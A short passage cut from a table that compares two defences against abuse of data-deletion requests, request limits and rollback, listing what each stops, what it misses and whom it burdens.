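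| Limit on number of requests | Floods, attacks that need many deletions | Attacks that need only a few records | People and companies with a lot of data | No |
| Rollback | Any damage the provider notices in time | Damage it doesn't notice | Earlier deletions, until the provider repeats them | No |
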